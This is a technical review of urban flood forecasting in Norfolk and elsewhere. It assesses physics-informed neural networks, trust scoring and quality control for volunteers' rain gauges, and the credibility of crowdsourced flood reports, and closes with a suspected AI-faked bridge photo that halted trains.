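For a driver, a false alarm may well be less harmful than a missed flood, because it usually means only a detour. D'Costa and colleagues make the same argument for traffic routing. But false alarms can do more harm when they cover much of the map. When nearly 30% of the map appears wet and only 9.3% is, an ambulance dispatcher may find no route that looks dry.

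The ratio also applies to individual pixels, but cities decide whether to close whole streets. If a model marks four of the ten flooded pixels on one block, a supervisor would probably still send a crew, so the city may not miss the street even though the model missed six pixels. A few pixels wrongly marked as flooded may also be enough to close a dry road. A city should repeat the calculation with whole road segments and its own estimates of the two costs.

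Raising recall further soon adds many more false alarms than it avoids misses. Counting each wet pixel a hundred times instead of ten avoids another 13 misses but adds about 421 false alarms, or 32 for each miss avoided. D'Costa and colleagues describe the resulting model as hedging, because it spreads a thin layer of water over most of the map.

The terrain-based false-alarm penalty is meant as a compromise, and it beats the uniform penalty on every measure in the table. But per 100 flooded street pixels, the model with this penalty misses 61 and raises 44 false alarms, both more than the plain model. On this split, the plain model is therefore the better choice however misses are weighted against false alarms.

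### Is it the physics or the weighting?

Unlike the plain model, the physics model has a gravity penalty and counts errors on wet pixels ten times as heavily. D'Costa and colleagues credit its high recall mainly to the gravity penalty, which they think steers water into low streets, but the weighting alone could raise recall.

Suppose that, given everything in the inputs, a pixel has a probability $q$ of standing under a depth $d$ of water and is otherwise dry. If errors on wet pixels count $w$ times, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is

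$$\hat y=\frac{q\,w\,d}{q\,w+1-q}.$$

If a pixel has a 4% chance of flooding to 20 cm, the best prediction is 0.8 cm with no extra weight, 5.9 cm with a weight of 10 and 16.1 cm with a weight of 100. With a threshold of 1 cm, the plain model would mark the pixel as dry and the weighted models would mark it as flooded. Weighting produces more hits, many more false alarms and a higher average error. The physics model differs from the plain model in these same ways.

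The gravity and mass penalties together amount to less than 1% of the squared error at the end of training, which supports the same conclusion. This evidence is not conclusive, because the penalties may have had more effect earlier in training. The smoothness model complicates the conclusion further, since it had the same tenfold weight and detected almost no flooding. However, smoothing erases narrow shapes such as streets, so that model is a poor guide to the effect of weighting alone.

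A model with the tenfold weight and no penalties still needs to be tested. It would also be useful to lower the plain model's threshold until it raised as many false alarms as the physics model, then compare their misses. If the plain model missed no more than the physics model, the city could get the same result from the existing network by changing only its threshold.

Giving extra weight to wet places need not produce many false alarms. *A Geometry-Informed Neural Operator surrogate of LISFLOOD-FP* (Garofalo, Limardo and colleagues, 2026) describes a surrogate for the Italian city of Forlì that gives extra weight to places that are wet in either the simulation or the prediction, so false water is penalized as heavily as missed water. Averaged over 38 test events, only about 7% of the area it predicted as flooded at the flood's peak was a false alarm. However, the Forlì map is much coarser,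 with 659 polygons of typically 25 hectares, which are too large to show narrow streets.

### A mass balance for individual streets

*Improving Real-Time Street-Scale Flood Forecasting in Coastal-Urban Environments*, Roy's 2026 dissertation at the University of Virginia, provides better evidence that physics can help. Roy found that adding a mass-balance penalty to an LSTM for Norfolk's streets improved the accuracy of depth forecasts by 13.9%.

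The LSTM predicts both the depth and the volume of water on a street segment. According to Roy's published data record, the penalty uses the hourly volumes of inflow, outflow, rain and pipe flow. In outline, the account it checks is

$$\Delta V = V_{\text{in}}-V_{\text{out}}+V_{\text{rain}}-V_{\text{pipe}},$$

with the last term negative when a pipe spills water back onto the street. This is closer to real conservation of mass than the five-by-five square, because it includes water from neighbouring ground and from the drains. The flow volumes enter only the penalty, which applies during training, so a working forecast should not need them.

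Here the penalty made the depth forecasts more accurate, whereas D'Costa and colleagues' physics model had a higher average error than the plain one. The two networks differ in many ways, but the contrast is consistent with the suspicion that the tenfold weighting caused much of the increase in error. Models trained with an earlier mass-conservation penalty, described in *Physics-informed neural networks as surrogate models of hydrodynamic simulators*, outperformed purely data-driven models by up to 25% on an inland flood simulation and a regional tidal model.

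If the 13.9% gain in Norfolk refers to average error, and that error is around 5 cm as in the other street models, the gain is only about 7 mm. The data cover 22 flood-prone streets and 20 storms from 2016 to 2018, with simulated depths as the ground truth. A lower average error also doesn't show whether the LSTM finds more of the impassable streets.

### Testing on a storm the network has not seen

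The random splits put moments of the same storm into both the training and the test data, a weakness they share with the Norfolk groundwater tests. If consecutive samples are 15 minutes apart at the same place, each shares nearly all its depth maps with the next. With 80% of the samples in training, the chance that at least one of a test sample's two neighbours is also in training is

$$1-0.2^2=0.96.$$

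D'Costa and colleagues also used the 60 test samples to decide when to stop training, which gives every model a small further advantage.

They avoided both problems in a second test, where they trained the models on one storm and scored them on all 150 samples of the other. They report recall ($r$) and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so precision is $p = F_1 r/(2r-F_1)$. The last three columns below are calculated from their scores, per 100 flooded street pixels.

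| Test | Recall, plain | Recall, physics | Misses avoided | Extra false alarms | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main random split | 0.545 | 0.849 | 30 | 201 | 6.6 |
| Unseen 2022 storm | 0.281 | 0.613 | 33 | 108 | 3.3 |
| Unseen 2017 storm | 0.398 | 0.606 | 21 | 175 | 8.4 |

On the unseen 2022 storm, the plain model missed 72% of the flooded street pixels, although its average error was under 2 cm. The physics model missed 39%. The gap in recall, the share of flooded pixels a model finds, was about 33 percentage points both on that storm and on average over the random splits, because both models lost about 16 points on the 2022 storm. On the 2017 storm, the gap shrank to 21 points. D'Costa and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the benefit of physics grows on unseen storms, because the physics model's recall on the 2022 storm was more than twice the plain model's.

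The break-even ratio more than doubles from one storm to the other. A city that considers a miss five times as bad as a false alarm would choose the physics model based on the 2022 storm and the plain model based on the 2017 storm. Two storms are too few to decide between the models, and far too few to support a claim that either is safe.

The two storms were also similar in size. In *AI-Driven Temporal Super-Resolution for Flooding Prediction in Norfolk, Virginia*, Kumar, McSpadden and colleagues list 3.93 inches (100 mm) of rain in a day and a surge of 1.17 m for the 2017 storm, and 3.40 inches (86 mm) and 1.25 m for the 2022 storm. If recall falls this far between such similar storms, it could fall further in a cloudburst like the one in August 2026.

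Training on a single storm severely limits a network, and adding storms may help more than adding any physical penalty. Kumar and colleagues trained a different network, a Fourier neural operator with no physical penalties, on other Norfolk storms and tested it on the storm of September 2022. They used four storms in rotation, three for training and one for tuning. The network breaks a map into waves of different lengths and learns how to adjust the longest ones. Its average error was 0.7 cm, and its F1 score was above 0.8 for water deeper than 30 cm. D'Costa and colleagues' physics model had an F1 score of 0.419 on the same storm.

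The two tests differ too much to attribute the improvement to the extra storms alone. Kumar and colleagues averaged the maps to a 10 m grid, which removes the narrowest flooded corridors, and the test storm's rain and surge lay within the range of the other four storms. Their network also starts from two hours of simulated depths. They scored shallow, medium-depth and deep water separately, which is much more useful to a road crew than a score based on a single 1 cm threshold. When they trained the network on hourly maps alone, it missed more of the deep water (recall fell), although its deep-water predictions remained reliable (precision stayed above 0.95).

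*Integrating Newton's Laws with deep learning for enhanced physics-informed compound flood modeling* (2025) offers some evidence that physical penalties help on unseen storms, though again from a single test storm. Its coastal flood model was trained on four storms, tuned on a fifth and tested on a sixth. The penalties reduced the model's errors, most of all at the height of the storm.

A study of many more storms shows how much a random split can overstate a model's accuracy on new floods. In *Fusing Earth observation embeddings and spaceborne terrain with meteorological forcing*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on water depths that surveyors measured from 5,689 high-water marks left by 39 floods in the United States and Puerto Rico. With a random split, the average error at the marks was 39 cm and the predictions explained 29% of the variation in depth. When they held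 out eleven whole floods instead, the error rose to 57 cm and the share explained fell to 3%. Always predicting the median depth would have done just as well. Many of the held-out marks were in new places as well as new storms, so this test was harder than predicting a new storm in Norfolk.

The Forlì surrogate is a counterexample. Garofalo and colleagues trained it on 24 past events, each simulated once as it happened and eight times with rain and river levels scaled up or down by as much as 20%. They tested it on 38 other events and scored it by the critical success index, which divides the hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. At a depth of 5 cm, the score was 0.936 on held-back variants of the training events and 0.934 on the unseen events. At 30 cm, it fell from 0.901 on the variants to 0.844 on the unseen events. The surrogate needs no recent depth maps because it starts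 from normal river levels and uses its own forecasts as input for 72 hours.

Part of this success comes from testing only on milder floods, because Garofalo and colleagues put every event in their most severe class into the training set. Even so, the score at 5 cm dropped to about 0.81 in the two largest test floods. A city that copies this approach should reserve at least one of its worst storms for the test.

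It should also check the simulation itself, as Garofalo and colleagues did. The simulation used to train the Forlì surrogate scored only 0.6 against the officially mapped extent of the May 2023 flood.

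## Scoring the trustworthiness of volunteers' rain gauges

The street flood models described so far all need rainfall data, and official gauges are often too far apart to show how much fell on a given neighbourhood. Personal weather stations, which are low-cost instruments owned and maintained by private individuals, can fill the gaps, but their readings are often wrong. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Crowdsourced Rainfall Networks* (Chen, Behl and Goodall, 2021) rates each station by how well its past readings agree with those of its neighbours. In Houston, these trust scores made rainfall estimates more accurate in 48 of 62 storms. But they can't reveal a fault that most of the neighbours share, and a city that relies on them can end up rejecting the only gauge under a local cloudburst.

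### Why cities want private gauges

In the storm of August 2026, Norfolk's airport gauge recorded far less rain than fell on Ghent. The World Meteorological Organization recommends at least one gauge per 10 to 20 square km in urban areas, according to *Flood resilience through crowdsourced rainfall data collection* (Chen, Goodall and colleagues, 2022). For a city of Norfolk's size, that means roughly 9 to 17 gauges.

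Private stations can exceed that density. *Evaluation of high-intensity rainfall observations from personal weather stations in the Netherlands* (Rombeek, Hrachowitz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the country has one official automatic station per 1,000 square km but one private Netatmo gauge per 9 square km. In Houston, the density of private stations quadrupled between 2016 and 2019. More than 250,000 stations now send readings to the website Weather Underground, and each costs several hundred dollars, according to Duke University's *For Many Urban Residents, It’s Even Hotter Than Their Weather App Says*.

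Weather radar covers a whole city, but it measures rain indirectly and often underestimates it. *Personal weather stations in hydrology and meteorology* (Mazzoglio, Moccia and Ghaffaripour, 2026) describes a European project that merged radar with private gauges and cut the average underestimate of daily rain from about 28% to 3%. It also reports that during a short cloudburst in Bergen, Norway, in August 2023, private gauges recorded up to 44.2 mm in an hour, while the highest official reading was 25.5 mm.

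### How the readings go wrong

Most private gauges contain a tipping bucket, a small seesaw that tips each time it collects about 0.1 mm of rain, and software counts the tips. Leaves or insects can jam the seesaw, and a tilted gauge or one under a tree will miss some of the rain. Cleaning the gauge or running a garden sprinkler nearby can make it record rain when none fell. Most gauges have no heater, so snow may sit in the funnel and melt days later. In very heavy rain, the bucket can't tip fast enough, so the gauge records too little.

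If a Netatmo gauge loses contact with its indoor unit, the software may assign all the rain that fell during the outage to the moment the connection returns. If the indoor unit also goes offline, the data are lost. Owners can also change how much rain the software counts per tip, and about 15% of the gauges that Rombeek and colleagues studied had a custom setting.

In *Crowdsourced Rainfall Data Cleaning, Validation, Visualisation, and Application (WOW)*, O'Hara (2022) checked more than 2,700 private stations in Britain. About 40% gave good data throughout, 50% had intermittent faults and 10% were unreliable. The checks flagged 2.5% of the data for removal, but that share contained 95% of all the rain recorded. A few implausibly high readings can therefore ruin a rainfall total, even if a station works properly most of the time.

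### From readings to a trust score

The reputation system first groups stations by longitude, latitude and elevation using k-means clustering. This method assigns each station to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average position of its stations, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

Within each group, the system calculates a robust average, which gives less weight to readings far from the rest. For readings $x_i$, weights $w_i$ and average $m$,

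$$w_i=\frac{1}{S}\cdot\frac{1}{\dfrac{(x_i-m)^2}{\sum_j (x_j-m)^2}+\epsilon},\qquad m=\sum_i w_i x_i,$$

where $S$ makes the weights add up to 1. The weights depend on the average and the average on the weights, so the calculation starts from the plain mean and repeats until neither changes. This formula is a reconstruction, but with $\epsilon=0.1$ it reproduces the weights in the researchers' own example.

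The six readings in that example are 47.0, 42.2, 34.5, 40.1, 9.7 and 41.7. Their plain mean is 35.9. The first pass raises the average to 39.2 and the second to 40.1, before it settles at 40.4.

The system then converts each weight into a standardised score,

$$z_i=\frac{w_i-\bar w}{s_w},$$

where $\bar w$ is the average weight and $s_w$ the standard deviation of the weights. A positive score counts as evidence for the station and a negative one as evidence against it.

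A beta distribution stores this evidence. It describes how likely each possible value is for an unknown probability $p$, here the chance that the station behaves well:

$$f(p)\propto p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}.$$

The number $\alpha$ adds up the evidence for the station and $\beta$ the evidence against it. Both start at 1, which makes every value of $p$ equally likely. After each observation, the system updates them and reports the mean of the distribution on a scale from 0 to 10:

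$$\alpha\leftarrow\lambda\alpha+\max(z,0),\qquad \beta\leftarrow\lambda\beta+\max(-z,0),\qquad T=10\,\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

The forgetting factor $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of old evidence at each step. The table shows one update of six new stations without forgetting ($\lambda=1$).

| Reading | Weight | Score $z$ | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
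| 47.0 | 0.156 | −0.15 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 42.2 | 0.215 | 0.70 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 34.5 | 0.166 | −0.01 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 40.1 | 0.222 | 0.79 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| 9.7 | 0.022 | −2.074 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 41.7 | 0.219 | 0.74 | 5.0 | 6.4 |

For the station that read 9.7, $\alpha$ stays at 1 and $\beta$ rises to 3.074, so its trust is $10\times1/4.074$, or about 2.5.

Forgetting matters most when a good station breaks. In an invented example, a station with a trust score of 8.0 clogs and reads zero while its five neighbours all record the same amount of rain. Each of its observations then scores −2.24, the lowest possible in a group of six. Without forgetting, and with $\alpha=80$ and $\beta=20$ from a long record, its trust score falls below 5.0 after 27 observations. With a forgetting factor of 0.9 and correspondingly smaller totals ($\alpha=6.4$, $\beta=1.6$), it does so after two.

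The trust score is relative, so a city should not treat 5.0 as the line between working and broken gauges. The $z$ scores in a group always add up to zero, so some stations lose trust even when all of them are accurate. Six equally good stations would stay near 5.0. The formula also does not account for the size of the differences. If the readings in the example were a hundred times closer together, between 40.1 and 40.5, the lowest would still score −2.074, unless the software disregards small differences.

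### Tests in Norfolk, Durham and Houston

The researchers first tried the system in Norfolk in 2018, on Weather Underground stations. It reached a confident trust score within 10 to 20 observations of a station's installation, though a score that settles this quickly can still be wrong.

A test of 107 stations in Durham, North Carolina, over 149 days compared the resulting rainfall estimates with an official gauge. If a station's trust was below 5.0, the researchers replaced its reading with the robust average of its group. They then estimated rain between stations by inverse distance weighting, which gives nearby stations more influence. The root mean square error (RMSE) fell from 0.313 to 0.225 inches (8.0 to 5.7 mm). On days with more than an inch of rain, it fell by 41%, from 0.611 to 0.361 inches (15.5 to 9.2 mm).

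The Durham results are good, but they compare the trust scores with untreated readings, so they do not show how much the scores improve on a simple median of nearby stations. The median would also resist a single bad gauge, and it is much simpler to calculate. In the six-station example it is 40.9, close to the robust average.

The Houston test was harder because it used 15-minute rainfall data instead of daily data. It covered 18 private stations in two dense groups, and the researchers checked the estimates against the city's high-quality gauges. Trust scores improved the estimates in 48 of the 62 storms, with a median reduction in RMSE of 27.3%.

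The researchers also compared their method with an established quality check by de Vos and colleagues, described below. Trust scores gave better estimates in 44 of the 62 storms, with a median gain of 18.7%. In the preprint of *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Crowdsourced Rainfall Networks*, the same comparison produced 38 wins, 13 ties and a median gain of 13.4%. Trust scores did better in both versions, but the size of the gain evidently depends on how the comparison was made. The method also relies on neighbouring stations, so the gain should be smaller in a city where stations are scattered than in one where they are close together.

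### When the neighbours are wrong

Mike Bergin, an engineer at Duke University, argues that some stations may be a bit off but that many of them together are fairly reliable. That is true of errors that differ from one gauge to the next. If each of $n$ gauges has a random error of standard deviation $\sigma$ and all share a bias $b$, the typical error of their average is

$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}.$$

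If each gauge has a random error of 30% and they all read 18% low, a single gauge is typically off by 35%, the average of ten by 20%, and the average of a hundred by 18%. Adding more gauges of the same kind can't bring the error below 18%.

The bias of 18% is realistic, since Rombeek and colleagues cite it for Netatmo gauges even under ideal conditions. They also compared private gauges with 11 official Dutch stations during 1,760 periods of heavy rain. For each period, they averaged the five to ten nearest private gauges within 10 km. Over one hour, these averages were 36% lower than the official readings.

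Part of that gap was a real difference in rainfall. The researchers had picked the periods when the official gauge recorded the most rain, so places a few kilometres away had usually received less. Allowing for this reduced the gap to 22%, and multiplying the private readings by 1.22 to correct the instrument bias reduced it to 5%. A trust score would not have revealed this bias, because the gauges' readings agreed with each other.

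Cold weather can cause a more extreme version of this failure. In one Dutch winter event, when the temperature stayed below −1.4 °C, a whole group of private gauges recorded almost nothing while the heated official gauge nearby recorded precipitation. Adding the official gauge to that group would have lowered its trust score, because its correct readings disagreed with the others.

A robust average can be less accurate than a plain one. If leaves clog three of five gauges so that they read zero, while the other two correctly read 40 mm, the plain mean is 16 mm. The robust average is only about 4 mm, because the formula gives the two working gauges less weight. It sets the weights from the current readings alone, so a gauge's good past record does not increase its weight. The group's demonstrations include two untrustworthy stations among five, but not three.

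A single owner could also create a false majority. Someone who registers four of the seven stations in a group can set the consensus and lower the honest owners' trust scores. This could also happen by accident. For example, a school district might install the same model with the same wrong setting on every roof. CrowdQC, a check for temperature data that Mazzoglio and colleagues describe, excludes stations with identical coordinates, but an attacker could avoid it by entering slightly different coordinates for each station. A city could instead combine all of one owner's readings in a group into a single value before it calculates the average.

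The most serious failure for flood forecasting is rejecting a correct reading of a cloudburst. If one gauge in a group of six records 20 mm and the others record nothing, the robust average is 0.4 mm. If the gauge that recorded 20 mm is new, its trust score would fall from 5.0 to 2.4, and the Durham procedure would then replace its reading with 0.4 mm.

A good record protects a station only briefly. The hypothetical station above, with a trust score of 8.0 and a forgetting factor of 0.9, would fall below 5.0 after two observations, or half an hour into the storm at 15-minute intervals. A forgetting factor that quickly lowers the score of a clogged gauge also quickly lowers the score of a working gauge if it is the only one under the rain.

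No one can tell from the readings alone whether such a gauge is faulty. *A guide to using three open-source quality control algorithms for rainfall data* (El Hachem, Seidel and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking at radar or stream flow to make a similar decision in another quality check. Until someone has checked these, a city would do better to run its flood model with both rainfall values than to delete the high one.

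### Other ways to check the gauges

De Vos, Leijnse and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Control for Crowdsourced Personal Weather Stations to Enable Operational Rainfall Monitoring*, also rely on neighbours, but they look for particular faults. Their method has four parts:

- The faulty-zero filter flags a gauge that reports no rain for several intervals while the median of its neighbours is above zero.
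- The high-influx filter flags a reading far above the neighbours' median.
- The station-outlier filter flags a gauge whose readings correlate poorly with those of most neighbours.
- A correction factor, which can change over time, adjusts each gauge's amounts.

De Vos and colleagues found that hourly rainfall readings in Amsterdam were still 11.3% too low after these checks. Using an outside estimate of the network's overall bias reduced the remaining bias to 0.2%. This is direct evidence that comparing neighbouring gauges isn't enough to correct an error they share, but that adding a modest amount of outside information can be.

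Bárdossy and two colleagues published a different approach in 2021, which compares private stations with a trusted reference network. It assumes that a private gauge may get the amounts wrong but that its readings still rank the hours correctly from driest to wettest. The method marks the wettest 1% of hours at each station. It rejects a private station if its marked hours match those of the nearest reference gauge less closely than expected for the distance between them.

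It then corrects the amounts by rank. If a reading is higher than 99% of the station's other readings, the method looks up the amounts with that rank at nearby reference gauges and estimates the station's rainfall from them. Finally, it flags single readings that differ too much from the reference network's predictions. Because the reference gauges are independent of the private ones, this method can correct a bias that all the private gauges share.

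El Hachem and colleagues ran both methods on the same 134 stations around Amsterdam. They also ran the stations' data through GSDR-QC, a set of 25 checks that other researchers had designed for a global rainfall dataset.

| Method | Outside data needed | What it removes or changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust scores | None | Replaces readings from low-trust stations | Follows the majority |
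| De Vos | None, but an estimate of overall bias helps | Flags single readings and corrects each station's amounts | Leaves shared bias without outside data |
| Bárdossy | Reference gauges or corrected radar | Rejects whole stations, corrects amounts, flags single readings | Loses many stations |
| GSDR-QC | Gridded rainfall data and local maximum values | Removes single readings | Misses false zeros, corrects no bias |

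All three methods tested improved the data, and none was best overall. In the storm of 29 May 2018, the Bárdossy method scored best but kept only half of the stations on average, and the de Vos method missed the highest peaks. In another storm, both the de Vos method and GSDR-QC failed to detect a gauge with an obviously false total of more than 30 mm.

The test probably favoured the Bárdossy method. The area had only one official hourly gauge, so the researchers used 20 points from gauge-corrected radar as its reference network. They scored all the methods against radar data of the same kind. El Hachem and colleagues caution that four storms in one area are not a proper benchmark.

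Newer work mostly improves and combines these methods. Rombeek and colleagues found that 93% of the high-influx flags in their data followed at least 15 minutes without a transmission. Much of that rain was probably real but had been reported in one batch, so deleting it would make the total too low. *Recent developments in the quality control of personal weather stations data* (Seidel, Petersson Wårdh and colleagues, 2025) shows how to correct such peaks. It also adds a skill score for stations that pass the Bárdossy test, so users no longer have to treat all accepted stations as equally good.

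*Open-source tools for processing opportunistic rainfall sensor data* (Chwala, Overeem and colleagues, 2026) describes pypwsqc, a free software package that brings together several of these checks. According to Mazzoglio and colleagues, it now includes the de Vos and Bárdossy methods as separate modules. A city could use the de Vos filters to remove false zeros and sudden peaks, then correct the rainfall amounts with its official gauges.

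Strict rules about missing data can also remove most of a network's records. When Rombeek and colleagues required every five-minute interval to be present, only 41% of the station records remained. When they required at least 10 of the 12 intervals in an hour (83%), 84% remained.

### Who lives near a station

Quality checks cannot supply readings from neighbourhoods without gauges. Chen and colleagues mapped more than 100,000 private stations across the United States as of April 2019 and studied the 12 metropolitan areas with the most stations. They counted a watershed as poorly covered if it had fewer than one station per 10 square km. In Atlanta, 40% of urban watersheds were poorly covered, as were 30% in Houston and none in Seattle, Denver or San Francisco.

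Income explains much of the pattern. The researchers estimated the chance that a census tract (a neighbourhood of a few thousand people) has at least one station, holding population, housing density and home ownership at their averages. In Houston, the chance was 19% in the poorest quarter of tracts and 81% in the richest. In Chicago, the figures were 7% and 45%. The differences were much smaller in Seattle, where the chance was above 66% at every income level.

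In most of the areas, tracts with more flood insurance claims were also more likely to have a station. This could help flood forecasting, because Chen found in *Advancing the Utility of Crowdsourced Rainfall Networks for Improved Community Flood Resilience* that dense private stations better capture the local storms behind such claims. But Chen and colleagues point out that claims are more common where people own their homes and the homes are worth more. A flooded district of uninsured renters may have few claims and few gauges, and could look safe in both records.

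Sparse coverage also makes the remaining gauges harder to use. Rombeek and colleagues discarded readings that had fewer than five neighbouring stations to check them against, while El Hachem and colleagues used the de Vos method but kept readings that it could not check. Readings from a lone gauge in a poor district are therefore either discarded or used unchecked.

Coverage can also shrink, because the owners pay for the stations and can switch them off at any time. Mazzoglio and colleagues cite a warning that cities may already have passed "peak Netatmo". The Dutch figures are weak evidence against such a decline, because Rombeek and colleagues could download data only from stations still online in February 2024, which left out every station that had closed by then.

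Cities can fill some of the gaps. In Baltimore, researchers and residents have installed a network of weather stations in underserved areas, as Owen reports in *Fixing Baltimore's unequal weather data coverage*. The county around Houston spaces its roughly 175 official gauges evenly, but Chen and colleagues recommend putting new public gauges where private ones are scarce. A city still needs some trusted public gauges among the private ones to check whether those private gauges share the same error.

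## Flood reports from residents and drivers, and the street sensors that can check them

Residents, drivers and city crews are often the first to see a flooded street, and their reports can train a flood model or check its forecasts. But a street without a report may still have flooded, and a report can be mistaken or invented. In Norfolk, a plausibility check accepted 72% of drivers' flood reports on Waze. In New York, sensors mounted above the streets measure the water directly. Their readings also need checking, because about 94% of the events in the unfiltered data were neither floods nor snow.

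### Predicting the number of reports in a storm

*Modeling urban coastal flood severity from crowd-sourced flood reports using Poisson regression* (Sadler, Goodall and colleagues, 2018) describes two models trained to predict the number of street flooding reports per storm in Norfolk, Virginia, from rainfall, tides and other conditions. The data covered 45 storms from 2010 to 2016, with between 1 and 159 reports each. City staff made most of the reports, although the group's data collection, *Data-driven street flood severity modeling in Norfolk, Virginia USA 2010-2016* (2017), labels them crowd-sourced.

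One of the models was a Poisson regression, a standard method for predicting counts:

$$\lambda=e^{\,b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_kx_k},\qquad P(N=n)=\frac{\lambda^n e^{-\lambda}}{n!}.$$

Here the $x$ values are the conditions, the $b$ values are weights fitted to past storms, $\lambda$ is the expected number of reports and $N$ is the actual number. Each condition multiplies the expected count. If the weight for rain were 0.02 per millimetre, another 50 mm would multiply the expected count by $e^1$, or about 2.7.

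The formula also assumes that reports arrive independently, so a storm with 25 expected reports should nearly always produce between 15 and 35. But real reports come in clusters, because one crew on patrol may file a dozen in an hour. The other model, a random forest, does not need this assumption. It predicted the counts better and missed fewer floods, although 45 storms is a small sample for ranking two methods.

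Both models predict reports, which are only a proxy for flooded streets. If 40 streets flood and staff report half of them, the count is 20. If half the crews are off duty in the next storm, the same amount of flooding may produce only 10 reports, and a model trained on the counts will treat the second storm as milder.

The lack of a report is weak evidence that a street stayed dry. If a street has a probability $q$ of flooding, and people report a share $r$ of such floods, then

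$$P(\text{flood}\mid\text{no report})=\frac{q(1-r)}{q(1-r)+(1-q)}.$$

Suppose a street has a 20% chance of flooding. If it is a busy street where people report half of all floods, the absence of a report lowers the chance to 11%. If it is a quiet street where they report one flood in ten, the chance falls only to 18%. A model that treats every unreported street as dry will therefore underestimate how often quiet streets flood.

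### Which Waze reports to believe

Drivers using Waze report floods across much more of Norfolk than the city's record covers. In *Assessing Trustworthiness of Crowdsourced Flood Incident Reports using Waze Data*, Praharaj, Zahura and colleagues (2021) tried to identify which of 697 Waze reports from August 2017 to December 2018 were credible. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of conditions into a probability. They trained it on floods that city staff had recorded, then applied it to the drivers' reports.

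The model uses rain, tide, time of day, elevation and two other terrain measures. It also uses a proximity score, which is higher when other people report floods nearby in the same part of the day:

$$\text{proximity}_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{1}{d_{ij}^2},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance in miles between reports $i$ and $j$. Another report a mile away adds 1 to the score, and one a tenth of a mile away adds 100. Like the trust scores for rain gauges, this measure rewards agreement with neighbours.

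City staff had recorded the dates of floods but not the times. So Praharaj and colleagues split each of the 19 days with city reports into five periods, and kept the 70 of those 95 periods in which TUFLOW simulated more than 10 cm of water near the reported spot. They added 70 cases without flooding, drawn at random from places and times with no flood report. They trained the model on 98 of these 140 cases and tested it on the other 42.

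The model correctly classified 16 of the 20 floods in the test and all 22 of the other cases, an accuracy of 90.5%. Of the 697 Waze reports, 502 (72%) scored above the cut-off of 0.8.

That 72% is an estimate of the share of reports that fit the conditions for a flood. The researchers did not establish that those floods happened, and they acknowledge that their method does not directly identify false reports. The test was also easy, because 60 of the 70 cases without flooding came from periods with no rain. Spotting a mistaken report during heavy rain is much harder than telling a flood from dry weather. The researchers also appear to have chosen the cut-off using the same 42 test cases. Even with no false acceptances among 22 cases, the true rate of false acceptance could plausibly be as high as 13%.

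Some of the model's weights are hard to believe. All else equal, the odds that a report is credible are about 500 times lower between 6 pm and midnight than between midnight and 6 am, so a report that scores 90% at 3 am would score less than 2% at 8 pm. The researchers use time of day as a stand-in for traffic, but the effect is so large that much of it is probably due to the small sample, and its margin of error is very wide.

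About 39% of the reports that failed the check were the only flood report in their period, compared with 8% of those that passed. Many of the failed reports also came from periods without rain. Some were surely mistakes, but a burst water main can flood a street in dry weather, and a driver on a quiet road may be the only person who sees it. The check is therefore most likely to reject reports of floods that rain or tide forecasts could not have predicted.

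Praharaj and colleagues also warn that the city's record over-represents large floods and tidal floods. A model trained on it may give too little weight to reports of street flooding after a short burst of rain.

### Honest mistakes and uneven reporting

An honest report can be wrong about place, time or depth. Norfolk staff could enter a whole block as the location of a flood, and the researchers then moved the report to the block's lowest point. Mydlarz, Challagonda and colleagues (2023), in *FloodNet*, note that people's reports often have imprecise locations and seldom record how the depth changed. These errors can make a good forecast look bad, for example when a report places a flood on the wrong side of a junction.

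Even when every report is accurate, uneven reporting can give a misleading overall picture. Eos' *Alerting Communities to Hyperlocalized Urban Flooding* notes that a report needs a witness. For Waze, that witness must be driving with the app open. Roads with heavy traffic therefore produce more reports than equally flooded side streets, and the evening rush produces more than the middle of the night. The most dangerous floods may also produce few reports, because people stay at home.

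Reporting differs by neighbourhood too. *Uncovering the Drivers of Urban Flood Reports* (2025) analysed flood reports that Norfolk residents made between October 2019 and December 2024 through 311, the city's non-emergency service line. After allowing for rain, tide and terrain, it found that reports tended to be more common in areas with more Black residents and less common in areas with more Hispanic residents. The city's reporting portal had no Spanish version, which may partly explain why reports were less common there.

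Both demographic effects were small. The study's full model scored 0.80 on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Shuffling the rainfall data lowered the score by about 0.27, while shuffling the share of Black residents lowered it by about 0.02 and the share of Hispanic residents by about 0.01. Neither demographic weight was statistically significant.

The study interprets the higher reporting in Black neighbourhoods as a greater willingness to report, but those neighbourhoods may simply flood more. Its only measure of local exposure was the topographic wetness index, which barely improved the model, and it had no data on the pipes. The study also had to create its cases without reports, by assigning random locations to days when nobody reported a flood. Most of those days were presumably dry, so rain appears to matter more than it would if the model compared streets during a single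 storm.

A city can't reuse another city's correction for this bias. Earlier work cited in the Norfolk study found that areas with larger minority populations use 311 less. In Detroit, by contrast, *Crowd-based spatial risk assessment of urban flooding* found more flood calls in 2021 from areas with more poverty and more Black, immigrant and older residents. To tell whether an area floods more or only reports more, a city needs measurements that don't depend on who calls, at least on a sample of streets.

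### A faked picture that stopped trains

None of these studies documents a deliberately false flood report. The best evidence that a fabrication can disrupt infrastructure comes from a railway. On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire in north-west England, and a fake picture of a railway bridge in Lancaster spread on social media. It showed a partly collapsed wall and scattered debris, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025).

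Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it and found no damage. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports that the stoppage delayed 32 passenger and freight services. Two weeks later the picture's origin was still unverified, though people suspected it was made with AI, and no formal investigation had begun, according to CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025).

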